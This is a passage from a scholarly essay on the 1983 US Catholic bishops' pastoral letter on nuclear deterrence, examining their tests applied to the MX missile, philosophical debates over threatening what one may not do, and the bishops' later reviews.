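| The tests, oppositions and recommendations | 188–191 | Mostly prudential judgments |

In note 69, the bishops allow for different opinions on their judgment against first use, though it looks as absolute as the one against attacking cities. The judgment against first use rests on a forecast about escalation, so a Catholic who thought the forecast wrong could reject the conclusion. No new information about weapons or Soviet behaviour, however, could make it right to aim at a residential district.

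### Why the bishops did not condemn deterrence

Some people had urged the bishops to condemn every aspect of nuclear deterrence. The bishops explain in paragraph 192 why they didn't. The main argument they report is that a deliberate attack or an accidental detonation could quickly escalate into destruction out of all proportion to any moral purpose. They reply that condemning deterrence on this ground would require "highly technical judgments about hypothetical events".

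This reply is awkward because the bishops had relied on the same kind of judgment when they condemned first use. One difference is that a government can avoid the risks of first use by not firing first, while giving up the deterrent would carry its own, equally hypothetical risks, such as Soviet coercion of countries that could no longer retaliate. The bishops don't spell out this comparison, but it follows from their concern for the independence of nations in paragraph 174.

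The bishops also avoided claiming that deterrence had worked. In paragraph 169 they report the view that the absence of nuclear war since 1945 proves its success, and the objection that it does not. They quote John Paul II, who said in 1980 that nuclear arms had "probably" prevented a major war but asked whether they always would. In paragraph 192 the bishops acknowledge only "the role attributed to deterrence". They took this phrase from the second draft, where they had used it to explain why they merely tolerated the deterrent.

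Another argument for condemnation concerned intention rather than risk. As McCormick (2021) summarizes it, Germain Grisez argued that the deterrent depends on the prospect of millions of innocent deaths, so those who maintain it intend those deaths wherever the missiles are aimed. The government's targeting assurances, which the bishops had relied on earlier, would therefore not satisfy him. The bishops do not answer his argument in paragraph 192.

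The bishops admit in paragraphs 197 and 198 that many in their own ranks had doubts. These critics pointed out that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament, and feared that others would use even a conditional acceptance to justify building more weapons. The bishops consider the second concern justified. They hoped that the tests they set and the proposals they opposed would keep anyone from reading their acceptance as approval of any weapon the Pentagon wanted.

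### Applying the tests to the MX missile

The government had just proposed such a weapon. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, issued its report on 11 April, five days after the bishops' committee released its third draft. The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in silos that then held older Minuteman missiles. Reagan endorsed the plan on 19 April, two weeks before the bishops voted, and said that all the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed (Reagan Library, 1983).

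The MX could carry up to ten warheads and was accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, but Soviet missiles could also destroy it. According to Cavaiola and Dombey, officials had examined and rejected more than thirty ways of deploying land-based missiles, mostly because they cost too much, faced political opposition or offered too little protection. The United States already had missile silos, though these also offered little protection.

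This worried people because an attacker could destroy several warheads for each one it used. One hundred missiles with ten warheads each make 1,000 warheads. Cavaiola and Dombey assumed that the Soviet Union would aim two warheads at each silo, so an attack on all 100 would take 200. It could destroy at most 1,000 warheads, or five for each one used. In practice, some attacking warheads would fail or miss. The study estimated that about 10 percent of the MX force would survive an attack in 1990 and about 5 percent in 1996, as Soviet accuracy improved. The attack would then destroy about 900 warheads in 1990 and 950 in 1996, or 4.5 and 4.75 for each one used, which is close to the maximum.

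The number of warheads on each missile matters most here. The Minuteman III missiles that the MX would replace carried three warheads each, so the same 200 attacking warheads could have destroyed at most 300 warheads. With the MX in the same silos, the Soviet Union would have more than three times as much to gain from an attack. Against missiles with one warhead each, it would use 200 warheads to destroy only 100.

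Many Soviet missiles had the same weakness. The large SS-18 carried up to ten warheads and stood in a silo, so two accurate MX warheads might destroy ten Soviet ones. In a crisis, each side could gain by firing first and risked losing much of its land-based force if it waited. Cavaiola and Dombey calculated that if the United States absorbed a Soviet attack before retaliating, the MX would supply less than 1 percent of the surviving US warheads. If the United States launched all 100 missiles before Soviet warheads arrived, about 950 MX warheads would be available. The missile was therefore most useful to a government prepared to launch on warning of an attack. In paragraph 189, the bishops warn against command systems that become "mere hair triggers for automatic launch on warning".

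The President's Commission on Strategic Forces answered much of this. It argued that Soviet planners could not easily destroy the bombers and the silos together. If they fired at both at once, missiles from submarines near the coast would hit the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before the silos were hit, and the president could launch the MX after those nuclear explosions had confirmed the attack. The commission also noted that 100 MX missiles were too few to attack all the Soviet silos. At two warheads per silo they could cover 500, and the Soviet Union had nearly 1,400 land-based launchers. But the MX was only part of the planned build-up, and Soviet planners would have had to consider the whole American force. Cavaiola and Dombey expected the number of American warheads that could destroy hardened targets and were likely to survive a Soviet attack to rise from 1,400 in 1983 to 6,700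 in 1996. The commission accepted the argument against putting many warheads on one missile, and recommended a small single-warhead missile for the 1990s.

The silo-based MX closely matches the first type of weapon opposed in paragraph 190, since it was vulnerable and could destroy hardened targets quickly. The bishops avoided naming it in the main text, but in note 84 they write that "several experts in strategic theory" would place the MX and the Pershing II in this category. The Pershing II was a shorter-range missile that NATO planned to station in West Germany later that year. By citing experts, the bishops separated their objection to a type of weapon from the factual question of which weapons were of that type.

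The case against the MX is stronger on some of paragraph 188's three tests than on others. The missile does badly on the requirement that deterrence serve only to prevent nuclear use. The commission wanted it partly to deter a conventional attack on NATO, and wanted it to be able to carry out a "controlled, prompt, limited attack on hard targets". Cavaiola and Dombey thought this capability might matter in a limited nuclear war with a series of strikes and counterstrikes, which is very close to what the bishops said nobody should plan for. Supporters could reply that being able to fight such a war prevents it, but the bishops had considered that argument and were not persuaded.

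Sufficiency is harder to apply. The commission believed that the Soviet Union could destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its land-based force, while the United States could not do similar damage with all of its own. If so, the MX would reduce a Soviet advantage rather than create an American one. But the United States may not have needed the MX to deter an attack. Even without it, about 6,000 American warheads would have survived a Soviet strike that came after some warning. Some analysts measured sufficiency by the ability to destroy Soviet cities and industry, and by that measure both countries had many times what they needed. The bishops offered no measure of their own, and they could hardly use this one because they forbade attacks on cities.

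The disarmament test depends on predicting how the Soviet Union would respond. The commission argued that the Soviet Union would have little reason to negotiate if the United States cancelled its only new land-based missile. It thought the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had come about only because the United States was building a defence of its own. Opponents answered that the new bombers, submarines and cruise missiles gave Soviet leaders enough reason to negotiate. The New Leader's *The Politics of Saving the MX* said the commission's findings appeared to be "a recipe for acquiring the MX, nothing more". Successful talks might also have achieved little. Cavaiola and Dombey found that the United States could complete most of its planned build-up within the limits it was proposing to the Soviet Union, by retiring older weapons first. It would still have had almost as many warheads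 able to destroy silos.

The bishops put the burden of proof on those who believed nuclear war could be kept limited, but they did not say who had to prove that a new weapon would help or hinder disarmament. An administration could therefore defend almost any missile as a bargaining chip. The opposition in paragraph 190 was harder to evade because it depended on features of the weapon that engineers could estimate.

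In March 1985, days before an important funding vote, the bishops openly urged Congress to reject the MX missile, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Reject MX, U.S. Catholic Bishops Urge*. Bernardin said experienced strategists feared that the MX, together with Soviet countermoves, would make relations between the superpowers "strikingly more dangerous". He also said the money should go to the poor at home and the hungry abroad. This second argument comes from the Holy See's older complaint that the arms race takes resources from people who need them, not from the three tests.

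### Four things the bishops left unstated

The bishops say that deterrence cannot be a long-term basis for peace and, in paragraph 189, that progress away from it "must not be delayed", but they give no deadline and don't say how many years count as long-term.

The bishops also gave no measure of progress. "Deep cuts" could mean a quarter of the arsenal or nine-tenths of it. They didn't make clear whether they meant to judge effort or results. In the letter's opening summary, they call deterrence justifiable "only in conjunction with resolute determination to pursue arms control and disarmament", and a government could show determination for many years without removing a warhead. If they meant results, the record was already poor. In paragraph 203 they describe the achievements of arms control as "far too limited and partial", and in paragraph 208 they say the superpowers had broken their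 promise in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty to make serious efforts to reduce their arsenals. They accepted deterrence anyway, so past failure was evidently not enough to rule it out.

The bishops also did not appoint anyone to judge whether the government had met their conditions. They call for public scrutiny in paragraph 187 and say in paragraph 195 that they are "prepared and eager" to take part in the debate, which makes them participants whose opinion deserves attention. If they announced that the government had failed to meet the conditions, that would be another prudential judgment, and Catholics could disagree with it as they could with the original acceptance.

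Finally, the bishops did not say what would follow if negotiations failed, and they left out Krol's 1979 warning that the Church would then almost certainly condemn possession of nuclear weapons. They also said in paragraph 205 that they did not advocate unilateral disarmament. If negotiations collapsed, a president who took the letter seriously would have reason to think deterrence had lost its moral justification, but would not know whether to dismantle the missiles, take them off alert, or keep them and try to reopen the talks.

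## Whether the conditional acceptance was coherent

In paragraph 137 of the letter, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops asked whether a nation may threaten what it may never do, but they accepted the American deterrent without answering. McCormick, a Jesuit moral theologian who surveyed the debate in 1983, noticed that they had discussed the problem of intention in earlier drafts and left it out of the final one. Over the next four years, theologians, philosophers and a senior British civil servant argued over whether the bishops' conditional acceptance made sense without addressing intention.

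### The argument from intention

The argument against deterrence rests on two premises: that it is wrong to intend what it is wrong to do, and that a nuclear deterrent involves a conditional intention to do wrong.

The first premise is an old one in Catholic ethics. McCormick illustrates it with a man who says he will commit adultery if the weather is too bad for tennis. Morally, he is already an adulterer, even if the weather stays good. According to Plough's *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence*, the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people should exclude some kinds of act, such as murder, from practical consideration altogether. Someone who plans to commit murder under certain circumstances has already failed to do that.

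McGray (1985), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, set out the bishops' difficulty as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. It is not permissible to use nuclear weapons in the way the deterrent threatens.
2. If it is not permissible to use them in that way, it is not permissible to intend to.
3. If it is permissible to keep the deterrent, it is permissible to intend to use the weapons.
4. It is permissible to keep some form of the present deterrent.

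The first two claims together imply that nobody may intend to use the weapons as threatened. The third then implies that nobody may keep the deterrent, which contradicts the fourth.

The bishops clearly held the second claim. In the summary of their letter, they write that no nuclear use violating discrimination or proportionality "may be intended in a strategy of deterrence". They also held the fourth, with conditions, and came close to the first because they doubted that nuclear use could be justified in almost any case. The philosopher David Hoekema thought the letter contained all the premises of a case against deterrence. Hollenbach (1986) reports in *Whither Nuclear Deterrence?* that Hoekema was tempted to read the letter as "a subtle kind of syllogism with a trick conclusion".

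### Giving up the deterrent

Grisez accepted the argument and wanted the United States to disarm. Grisez (1982) objected to "the precise intent to kill" in the American threat, not to nuclear weapons or deterrence as such. In a lecture, *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, he concluded that everyone who shares this intent should repent and immediately help to dismantle the deterrent, whatever the Soviet Union might do in response. McGray quotes him as having no doubt that the Soviet Union would respond by reducing the Western nations to "puppet states".

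Grisez rejected the common argument that the deterrent is a lesser evil than Soviet rule. He held that nobody can rationally weigh political freedom against millions of innocent lives, so people who talk of a lesser evil have simply chosen and then called their choice right. McCormick pointed out that Grisez needs the same kind of weighing himself, because anyone who accepts defensive war must decide when it does too much harm, for example whether the Soviet Union was right to lose twenty million lives resisting Germany. Grisez answered with the Golden Rule: leaders should not do to an enemy's population, even as a side effect, what they would not want done to their own. McCormick asked why they would not want it, and could see no answer that avoided comparing the harm with the good at stake. McCormick seems right, but this doesn't refute Grisez's main argument, because a ban on intending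 to kill the innocent requires no weighing.

Russell Shaw, the bishops' conference's secretary for public affairs, reached a similar conclusion in 1985. According to Hollenbach, Shaw thought the relevant question was what a person who approves the deterrent wills now. Shaw argued that since deterrence might fail, that person is willing for the weapons to be used. He accepted that the country might lose its liberty by disarming, but held that people are responsible for the evil they do, not for the evil others do to them once they stop.

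In 1987 Grisez published a book-length version of the argument, *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, with Joseph Boyle and the legal philosopher John Finnis. According to one review, they argued that the United States, Britain and France all based their security on threats to destroy cities, either one at a time in a series of exchanges or in a final retaliation, and that none of the three was bluffing. They thought the Soviet threat was real. The New York Review of Books quotes their statement that common morality requires the West to oppose the Soviets and also excludes the intent to kill innocents. They thought the prohibition had to take priority when the two duties conflicted.

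Johnson, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, found the book so compelling within its own framework that "it hardly matters that it is wrong". He accused the three of confusing a rule that developed over time, for prudential reasons, with the absolute command not to slay the innocent. If he is right, the rules of war leave more room for judgment than the three allowed. But this argument would not have helped the American bishops, who also treated the ban on attacking civilians as absolute.

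The bishops of the United Methodist Church, a large American Protestant denomination, rejected deterrence in a 1986 letter called *In Defense of Creation*; VQR describes them as condemning the strategy outright. They refused to bless deterrence even as a temporary measure, partly because the arms race had continued under it. However, they allowed the nuclear powers to keep their weapons for a strictly limited time while reducing them together in agreed stages, rather than asking the United States to disarm alone and at once. They based this on an "ethic of reciprocity". In practice, this is close to what the Catholic bishops had accepted, because missiles kept until an agreement removes them still deter, and their crews are still ready to fire them.

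The Methodist theologian Paul Ramsey, who had advised the Catholic committee, criticised the Methodist bishops' letter in *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism* (1988). He thought the bishops had mixed pacifism with just-war reasoning when they should have argued openly from one. A pacifist can ask a country to give up its weapons whatever happens next, but a just-war theorist has to say which uses of force are legitimate and whether a government may threaten them.

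### Intending what one may not do

The philosopher Gregory Kavka rejected the principle that it is wrong to intend what it is wrong to do. In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), he imagined a defender who can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliation would kill many innocent people and achieve nothing, so it would be wrong. But the defender has good reason to think the intention will prevent the attack, in which case nobody dies. Kavka concluded that it could be right to form the intention but wrong to act on it.

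People usually judge an intention by the act it leads to. Intending to rob a bank is bad because it makes the robbery more likely. A deterrent intention also has effects that do not depend on the act being carried out. Most importantly, it probably prevents the occasion for the act from arising. A tennis player's plan for what to do if it rains is different, because the plan does not make rain less likely.

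Kavka saw that this made it hard for good and rational leaders to intend to retaliate, because they would know that once deterrence had failed they would have no reason to do it. He later illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon that causes a day of painful illness. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there will be nothing left to gain by drinking, and anyone who realises this at midnight will struggle to form the intention. A leader could get round the problem by becoming the kind of person who would retaliate anyway, or by giving the decision to people or machines that would. On Kavka's account, good people might therefore have to make themselves worse to deter an attack.

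Richard Wasserstrom, another philosopher, thought this difference between before and after an attack made deterrence incoherent. According to Hollenbach, Wasserstrom argued that successful deterrence justifies everything done in its name, but that after an attack on American cities, retaliation would have nothing left to protect and would kill people who had no part in the crime. Hollenbach sympathised, but objected that Wasserstrom considered only attacks on cities and did not compare the chance that deterrence would fail with what a country might lose by giving it up.

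McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also rejected the argument from intention, though he believed there were other strong arguments against nuclear deterrence. He thought that whether a government may form such an intention depends on the probable results. Deterrence might still fail that test, because other things being equal "it is wrong to risk doing that which it would be wrong to do", as Hollenbach quotes him. Robert Goodin replied that nobody knows the relevant probabilities, because there are no data on how nuclear deterrence breaks down and no agreed theory to use instead. He said a government that relies on deterrence is "playing the odds without knowing the odds". Hollenbach answered that the results of disarming are just as uncertain, and that anyone responsible for other people's lives has to estimate both as well as they can.

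The Catholic bishops could not accept Kavka's solution without abandoning a principle they had just restated, the absolute prohibition on intending a massacre. His solution permits that intention if the forecast is good enough.

### Threats without intentions

The bishops of France published their letter, *Gagner la paix* (Winning the Peace), in November 1983. France had five missile submarines with sixteen single-warhead missiles each, eighteen land-based missiles and thirty-four strategic bombers. These were too few to destroy the Soviet Union's forces, so France threatened Soviet cities. Winters, in *After Tension, Detente*, quotes the bishops' admission that the Second Vatican Council had condemned this kind of attack. They still defended the policy because "threat is not use". They did not think it obvious that a threat is immoral whenever carrying it out would be immoral. They wrote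 that a country that has to choose between surrender and a counter-threat chooses the lesser evil "without claiming to make a virtue of it".

The West German bishops had given the subject one paragraph in an 81-page letter that April. They called mass destruction "a morally intolerable concept" that one must never carry out, but said that people regard the threat of it as particularly effective in preventing war. Winters takes this as approval of the threat. It reads more like a report of what strategists believed, and as Winters says, the German bishops offered no argument for it.

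Mertes and Leber (1983), two West German politicians, one a Christian Democrat and the other a Social Democrat, defended the nuclear threat in a letter to the American bishops in March. They conceded that threatening to use nuclear weapons was immoral "when isolated from objective and effect", but argued that the threat kept peace in freedom and that renouncing it would endanger both. Their position is closer to Kavka's than to the French bishops', because they judge the threat by what it achieves and do not try to separate it from the intention behind it.

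Winters argued that the French position fails whether or not the threat is sincere. If it is sincere, it includes the intention to destroy cities, which Catholic tradition condemns. If it is a bluff and all the responsible officials know, the Soviet Union will find out and the threat will stop working. If only the president and the prime minister know it is a bluff, everyone below them prepares in earnest to commit mass killing, and the Church has told them that they may. Winters concluded that the French bishops could save "either deterrence or morality, but not both".

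Other writers had tried to imagine a workable bluff. McGray describes Douglas Lackey's example, in which the United States builds silos and sends out submarines but has secretly disarmed every warhead. Thousands of people maintain those warheads, and it is hard to see how they could all fail to notice. The philosopher Anthony Kenny made the same point by comparing the deterrent with a revolver. One man can keep a revolver in a drawer and tell nobody that he will never fire it, but a democracy needs military units willing to launch and a parliament that approves. McGray adds that a bluff might be more dangerous than open disarmament, because an adversary who saw through it might attack.

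Some bishops avoided this problem by accepting possession without any threat. In May 1983 the Dutch bishops condemned every use of nuclear weapons and allowed governments to keep existing ones until negotiators agreed on reductions, but they approved no threats of any kind. The bishops of England and Wales had raised the same possibility with the British government the previous December. They asked whether any threat could deter effectively if Britain limited itself to threats it could morally carry out. If not, they suggested, Britain could at most possess the weapons without intending or openly threatening to use them. Winters, writing in 1984, knew of no public reply. He favoured possession without threats himself and thought that stronger conventional forces could support this position.

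Possessing nuclear weapons can deter an adversary even if the owner has no settled intention to use them, because the adversary cannot be sure what will happen. McGray quotes the Jesuit John Langan, who wrote that governments would be "extremely foolish" to presume that an opponent will never use its weapons immorally. McCormick reports that Langan also thought it useless and irrational to have nuclear weapons while firmly intending never to use them. The two remarks are compatible, because an adversary may still fear the weapons even if causing that fear is the owner's only reason to keep them.

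Michael Quinlan, a British civil servant who had spent much of his career in the Ministry of Defence, thought the position would not last. In *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Quinlan (1987) called it "less than a bluff", since the government would announce that it would never use the weapons and would sincerely mean it. The bishops would then have to hope that the Soviet Union did not believe the announcement. He conceded that this might work for some years, but thought that over decades, through crises and changes of government, an adversary might begin to believe it.

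He also asked what the position would mean for the people who choose targets, rehearse launches, and design, build and maintain the weapons. The bishops would be asking them to spend their working lives preparing for acts they must resolve never to commit. Some would come to think they were living a lie and leave, which would weaken the deterrent. This is the most serious practical objection to separating possession from intention, because possessing a nuclear force requires people to keep preparing to use it.

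Novak drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. According to McCormick, Novak placed the intention in the system itself, which people have designed to be ready for use, whatever any individual privately intends. He thought this readiness was moral because its purpose was to prevent nuclear attack and blackmail. McCormick answered that people build and run the system, so they either share its readiness, which brings back the original problem, or don't, in which case building the system makes little sense.

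### Threats a country could rightly carry out

If some nuclear attacks would be legitimate, a government can sincerely threaten them without a wrongful intention. William O'Brien, a political scientist at Georgetown University, was the main Catholic advocate of this view. In *Just-War Doctrine in a Nuclear Context*, O'Brien (1983) thought no deterrent would last unless the country was able and willing to fight the war it threatened. He therefore wanted officials to apply just-war rules early, when choosing strategies and weapons and training forces, and not only when critics judged the results. He also suggested that a war could be just overall despite serious violations, as most people believed the war against Hitler was, despite the bombing of German cities. The bishops could not have accepted that suggestion, since they allowed no exceptions to the rule against attacking civilians.

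The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, summarised his 1983 essay on the bishops as a criticism of twenty years of Western declarations that only a threat to annihilate Soviet civil society would prevent a nuclear attack. He favoured accurate weapons that could destroy military targets with far less harm to civilians. He also rejected the bishops' alternative, writing that the principle of deterrence and the principle of never using the weapons "mutually annihilate each other".

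Quinlan gave the most careful argument that a nuclear strike could be proportionate. He thought almost everyone would accept a counterattack that stopped a tyrant's aggression but unintentionally killed a hundred civilians, and would reject one that killed a hundred million. The harm must begin to outweigh the good somewhere between those numbers, at a point that depends on how bad the aggressor is. He noted that the war against Hitler had killed many millions of people, including a great many non-combatants, and that most people still thought it better than letting him win. A government could therefore build a force that would do no more damage than that point allowed, even in the worst case. Quinlan believed that such a force might still be very large and deter very well.

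He also disputed the bishops' forecast that a nuclear war would almost certainly escape control. He argued that an aggressor would have attacked believing that the West lacked the will to use its weapons. A limited nuclear strike would show that this was a mistake, and both governments would then have an overwhelming reason to stop. Each would also have large forces that the other could not destroy, so neither would need to fire quickly to avoid losing them. Quinlan said that the probability of escalation was never zero or 100 percent and varied enormously with circumstances, but he did not claim that it was unlikely. He also said that the bishops had been more confident than most of the experts they cited.

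Sydney Bailey, who debated Quinlan in London, did not see how anyone could weigh the harms. According to Hollenbach, he asked how to compare an attack that kills or injures 100,000 soldiers and several million civilians with the harm of a Soviet occupation of Iran or Australia. McCormick objected on different grounds to Langan's argument that a few conceivable nuclear attacks, such as one on a battleship at sea, would satisfy just-war rules. McCormick agreed that they might, but asked whether such a case could justify keeping "an arsenal that has no relationship to the abstract scenario". A government that wanted only to sink battleships would not need thousands of strategic warheads. Quinlan's argument avoids this objection because it starts from the force needed to stop a major aggression, but it requires him to accept perhaps millions of civilian deaths.

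There was also a strategic problem. Robert Tucker, a specialist in international relations, pointed out that a threat of mass destruction might best prevent war, while precise weapons might better limit the damage if war came, so a government may not be able to do both. Michael MccGwire of the Brookings Institution added that accurate weapons made it harder to reassure Soviet leaders that the West was not planning an attack. In the 1970s, Bruce Russett, the bishops' main consultant, had proposed a partial answer, a "countercombatant" deterrent that would threaten enemy troops but not cities or missile silos.

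Grisez would still have asked whether the deterrent depends on civilian deaths that nobody officially plans. McGray thought not, because the United States would welcome a way to hit the same targets without significant civilian casualties. Quinlan admitted that the prospect of such deaths "may well contribute to deterrence" but denied that this made the policy wrong. One test is to imagine a weapon that destroys every military target and harms no civilians. The deaths are a side effect if planners would gladly replace their warheads with it, but they are part of the threat if planners would refuse because Soviet leaders would then fear an attack less. Neither McGray nor Quinlan could show which choice American planners would make.

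### Where the bishops stood

Quinlan thought there were only three basic positions: that nuclear use and possession are both always wrong, that some use can be legitimate and so possession can be too, or that use is always wrong but possession for deterrence is acceptable. He held the second and thought the bishops held the third, which he considered incoherent. He argued that weapons deter only because someone might use them, so a country that relies on them for deterrence must at least refuse to rule out using them.

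The letter does not make clear which position the bishops held. McGray reports Hehir as saying they had left "a centimeter of ambiguity" about whether any nuclear use could be right. In the passage addressed to the armed forces, the bishops say they have ruled out "certain uses" of nuclear weapons, which suggests they had not ruled out others. The philosopher James Sterba therefore read them as allowing a threat of limited retaliation against military targets. McGray objected that the bishops never asked the government to redirect the weapons whose use would be disproportionate. He also asked why they would accept deterrence only as a step toward disarmament if they believed it rested on legitimate threats.

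Hehir himself defended the bishops' conditions as restraining deterrence in both time and purpose, an explanation Hollenbach found particularly clear. A government could learn from it what kind of deterrent the bishops would accept, but not whether that deterrent includes an intention to retaliate.

In 1982, Hollenbach distinguished the intention to use nuclear weapons, which he thought was never permissible, from the intention to prevent their use. In his view, a government that adopts a policy because it makes war less likely intends to avoid war, even if the policy includes a threat. He wanted moralists to judge particular policies by whether they made war less likely and arms reduction more likely, which comes close to the bishops' third test. McCormick replied that someone can intend both an end and the means to it. If the government prevents war by being ready to retaliate, it intends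 both to prevent war and, conditionally, to retaliate.

McGray tried to show that the bishops' position was consistent by denying that deterrence requires an intention to retaliate immorally. On his reading, the United States keeps its weapons ready and leaves the final decision open. It intends no immoral use, but it knows that a president under attack might order one out of fear or anger. He compares this to what Catholic moralists call a proximate occasion of sin, a situation that puts a person in serious danger of doing wrong. A person should normally leave such a situation, but may stay for a while if leaving at once would cause grave harm. He argues that the principle of double effect then permits the risk, because the government intends only to prevent an attack and merely foresees that it might do something terrible.

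This reading explains some of the bishops' recommendations better than their own reasons do. McGray thought that deploying the MX missile, or battlefield weapons near the front, came close to deciding in advance to use them, because an attack would leave almost no time to deliberate. That is a good reason for the bishops to oppose such weapons, even apart from their effect on stability.

The bishops' conditional acceptance of deterrence does not fit the administration's readiness to retaliate massively, which they knew about. That readiness is a conditional intention to do disproportionate harm, which the bishops forbid in their summary, and Clark's assurance about targeting does not remove it. The bishops could reply that they had accepted only a reformed deterrent. But then they needed to tell the government to drop its plans for massive retaliation immediately, and they did not.

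*Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence* offers a simpler explanation: the bishops were reluctantly deferring to the common belief that no workable alternative existed. This explains why they stopped short of condemning deterrence, but it does not remove the contradiction.

### Critics who wanted more deterrence

Another group thought the bishops had weakened a policy that was keeping the peace. The columnist Charles Krauthammer accused them of "not opposing deterrence itself, but simply what it takes to make deterrence work". McGray quotes his argument that weapons deter only when combined with the will to use them, so a country that renounces their use also renounces deterrence. The philosopher Eric Mack went further, saying the bishops had adopted a new principle that ruled out every feasible way of defending a nation by force. But the principle he meant, proportionality, was centuries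 old, and the bishops had explicitly allowed conventional defence. Krauthammer's criticism is harder to answer, though he underestimated how cautious a government may be when facing a country that has nuclear weapons but says it won't use them.

*Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age* (Novak, 1983) answered the bishops' first two drafts a month before the bishops voted. The essay filled much of an issue of *National Review*. A small group of lay people and clergy began it in January 1982 and sent drafts to more than 200 people for comment, according to Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Catholic Clergy and Laity*. Novak and the group argued that applying moral principles to questions such as missile policy was mainly the task of lay Catholics. They also thought that nearly every argument about preventing nuclear war depended on a judgment about the Soviet Union, and wanted that judgment made first.

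They wrote that the Soviet Union already had enough land-based missiles to attack every American silo and keep many warheads in reserve. They argued that if it was wrong for the United States to seek the ability to strike first, it seemed wrong to let the Soviet Union have it. Their comparison of missiles and silos leaves out American submarines and bombers, so it does not show that the Soviet Union could have disarmed the United States.

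Novak had a better reply to the complaint that nuclear weapons take money from the poor. Conventional forces cost far more, so a government that replaced nuclear threats with soldiers and tanks, as the bishops recommended for Europe, might have less to spend on welfare. He accepted the extra cost as "the price of moral behavior", but thought the bishops should admit that the poor might pay some of it.

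After the Cold War, Crisis Magazine's *Ten Years After the Bishops Again on War and Peace* repeated the complaint about the Soviet Union. It argued that the bishops had paid too little attention to the moral and political character of Soviet communism, and so had not prepared Catholics to understand why it collapsed. The bishops were tougher on the Soviet Union in the final letter than in their drafts. But a fuller account of Soviet tyranny would mainly have strengthened the case that the West had something worth defending, without justifying an intention to kill Soviet civilians in its defense.

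### Whether a condition can excuse an intention

If a man hires someone to kill his enemy's family should the enemy attack him, the arrangement is wrong for as long as it lasts, even if he is sincerely negotiating a truce and may succeed. His hopes for the talks do not change what he intends if they fail. Crisis Magazine made this point against the bishops' second draft, arguing that if nuclear weapons were an immoral means, no good purpose could make it acceptable to keep them. The condition that deterrence lead to disarmament therefore cannot justify a deterrent that includes an intention to kill unjustly. At most, it could give a government time to dismantle its weapons safely. Bailey held something like this view. He would have allowed possession only while a country worked vigorously to give up its conditional intention to use the weapons, but he thought this might take "perhaps a decade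 or more", and the intention would remain wrong throughout that time.

The condition makes much more sense if possession is dangerous but not wrong in itself. People often accept a serious risk for a limited time when the alternatives are worse, and how long the risk lasts then matters. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one war would be about 10 percent over ten years and 33 percent over forty. As Goodin said, nobody knows the real figure, and it surely changes from year to year. But unless the yearly risk falls quickly toward zero, the cumulative risk keeps growing. A government that accepts deterrence for a decade while it negotiates therefore accepts much less danger than one that accepts deterrence indefinitely, and it loses part of its justification if the talks stall.

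McGray adapts an example of Kavka's to show why someone might accept such a risk. Two enemies point guns at each other in a small room full of children. If one lowers his gun, he will almost certainly die, along with the children near him. If both keep aiming, sooner or later one of them will fire. The children are too close for either man to promise to hit only the other. McGray concludes that the two must find a way to disarm together, and that each may keep his gun raised until they do. The example supports temporary acceptance only if the man keeping his gun raised has not already decided to shoot despite the children.

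Tucker and Quinlan doubted that deterrence would be temporary. Tucker thought a world without nuclear weapons was close to utopian and did not want the justification of deterrence to depend on progress toward it. Quinlan pointed out that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build the weapons, and that East and West were unlikely to trust each other soon. He warned against accepting an unsatisfactory moral argument because one expects to need it only briefly. This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks the deterrent includes a wrongful intention and hopes to be rid of it soon. It matters less to someone who thinks possession is dangerous but not wrongful, because governments can reduce the number of weapons and the chance of using them long before they can abolish them.

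The bishops' acceptance is therefore coherent if they believed that a country could keep nuclear weapons without intending to use them wrongly, though they never said they believed this. If they did believe it, they also had to insist that the United States meet that standard immediately. Negotiating reductions may take years, but a government can stop planning massive retaliation without anyone else's agreement.

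## The bishops' own reviews in 1988 and 1993

In November 1985, two and a half years after the bishops adopted their letter, six of them argued at the conference's annual meeting in Washington that the government was already breaking the letter's conditions. They were Thomas Gumbleton, who had served on the drafting committee, and five other bishops associated with Pax Christi.

*Whither Nuclear Deterrence?* lists their evidence. The United States planned to deploy many new nuclear weapons over the next ten years. It was testing the MX, had deployed the Pershing II and was developing the Trident II for its submarines. The six thought all three missiles violated the demand to exclude first-strike weapons from the deterrent. They also warned that President Reagan's missile-defence programme could start a dangerous new round of the arms race, and said that arms control talks had made little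 progress.

Some of this evidence was stronger than the rest. The MX was the kind of vulnerable, silo-destroying weapon that the bishops had opposed in paragraph 190, but the Trident II was not, because a missile on a submarine is hard to find and destroy. The complaint about the talks was the most serious, since it applied to the whole deterrent.

The conference responded by voting to set up an Ad Hoc Committee on the Moral Evaluation of Deterrence. Bernardin, who had led the drafting of the pastoral letter and was by now a cardinal, chaired it. O'Connor, now the cardinal archbishop of New York, was a member. James Malone, the conference's president, said the study would rest on "the moral principles and moral judgments of the pastoral letter". The committee could therefore find that the government had failed the tests, but it could not change the tests.

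Russell Shaw, a member of the conference's staff, had already doubted that this kind of exercise could settle much. He was pleased that the bishops testified to Congress about particular weapons, but thought such judgments depended too heavily on changing facts to command the same assent as a judgment of principle. He wanted the bishops to decide whether deterrence itself was wrong.

### The vote at Collegeville

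The committee heard George Keyworth, Reagan's former science adviser, in December 1986 and Kenneth Adelman, the director of the government's arms control agency, in March 1987. The bishops approved the committee's report on 25 June 1988 at St John's University in Collegeville, Minnesota. They published it with a shorter pastoral reflection, *Building peace* (1988), on how people had received the 1983 letter.

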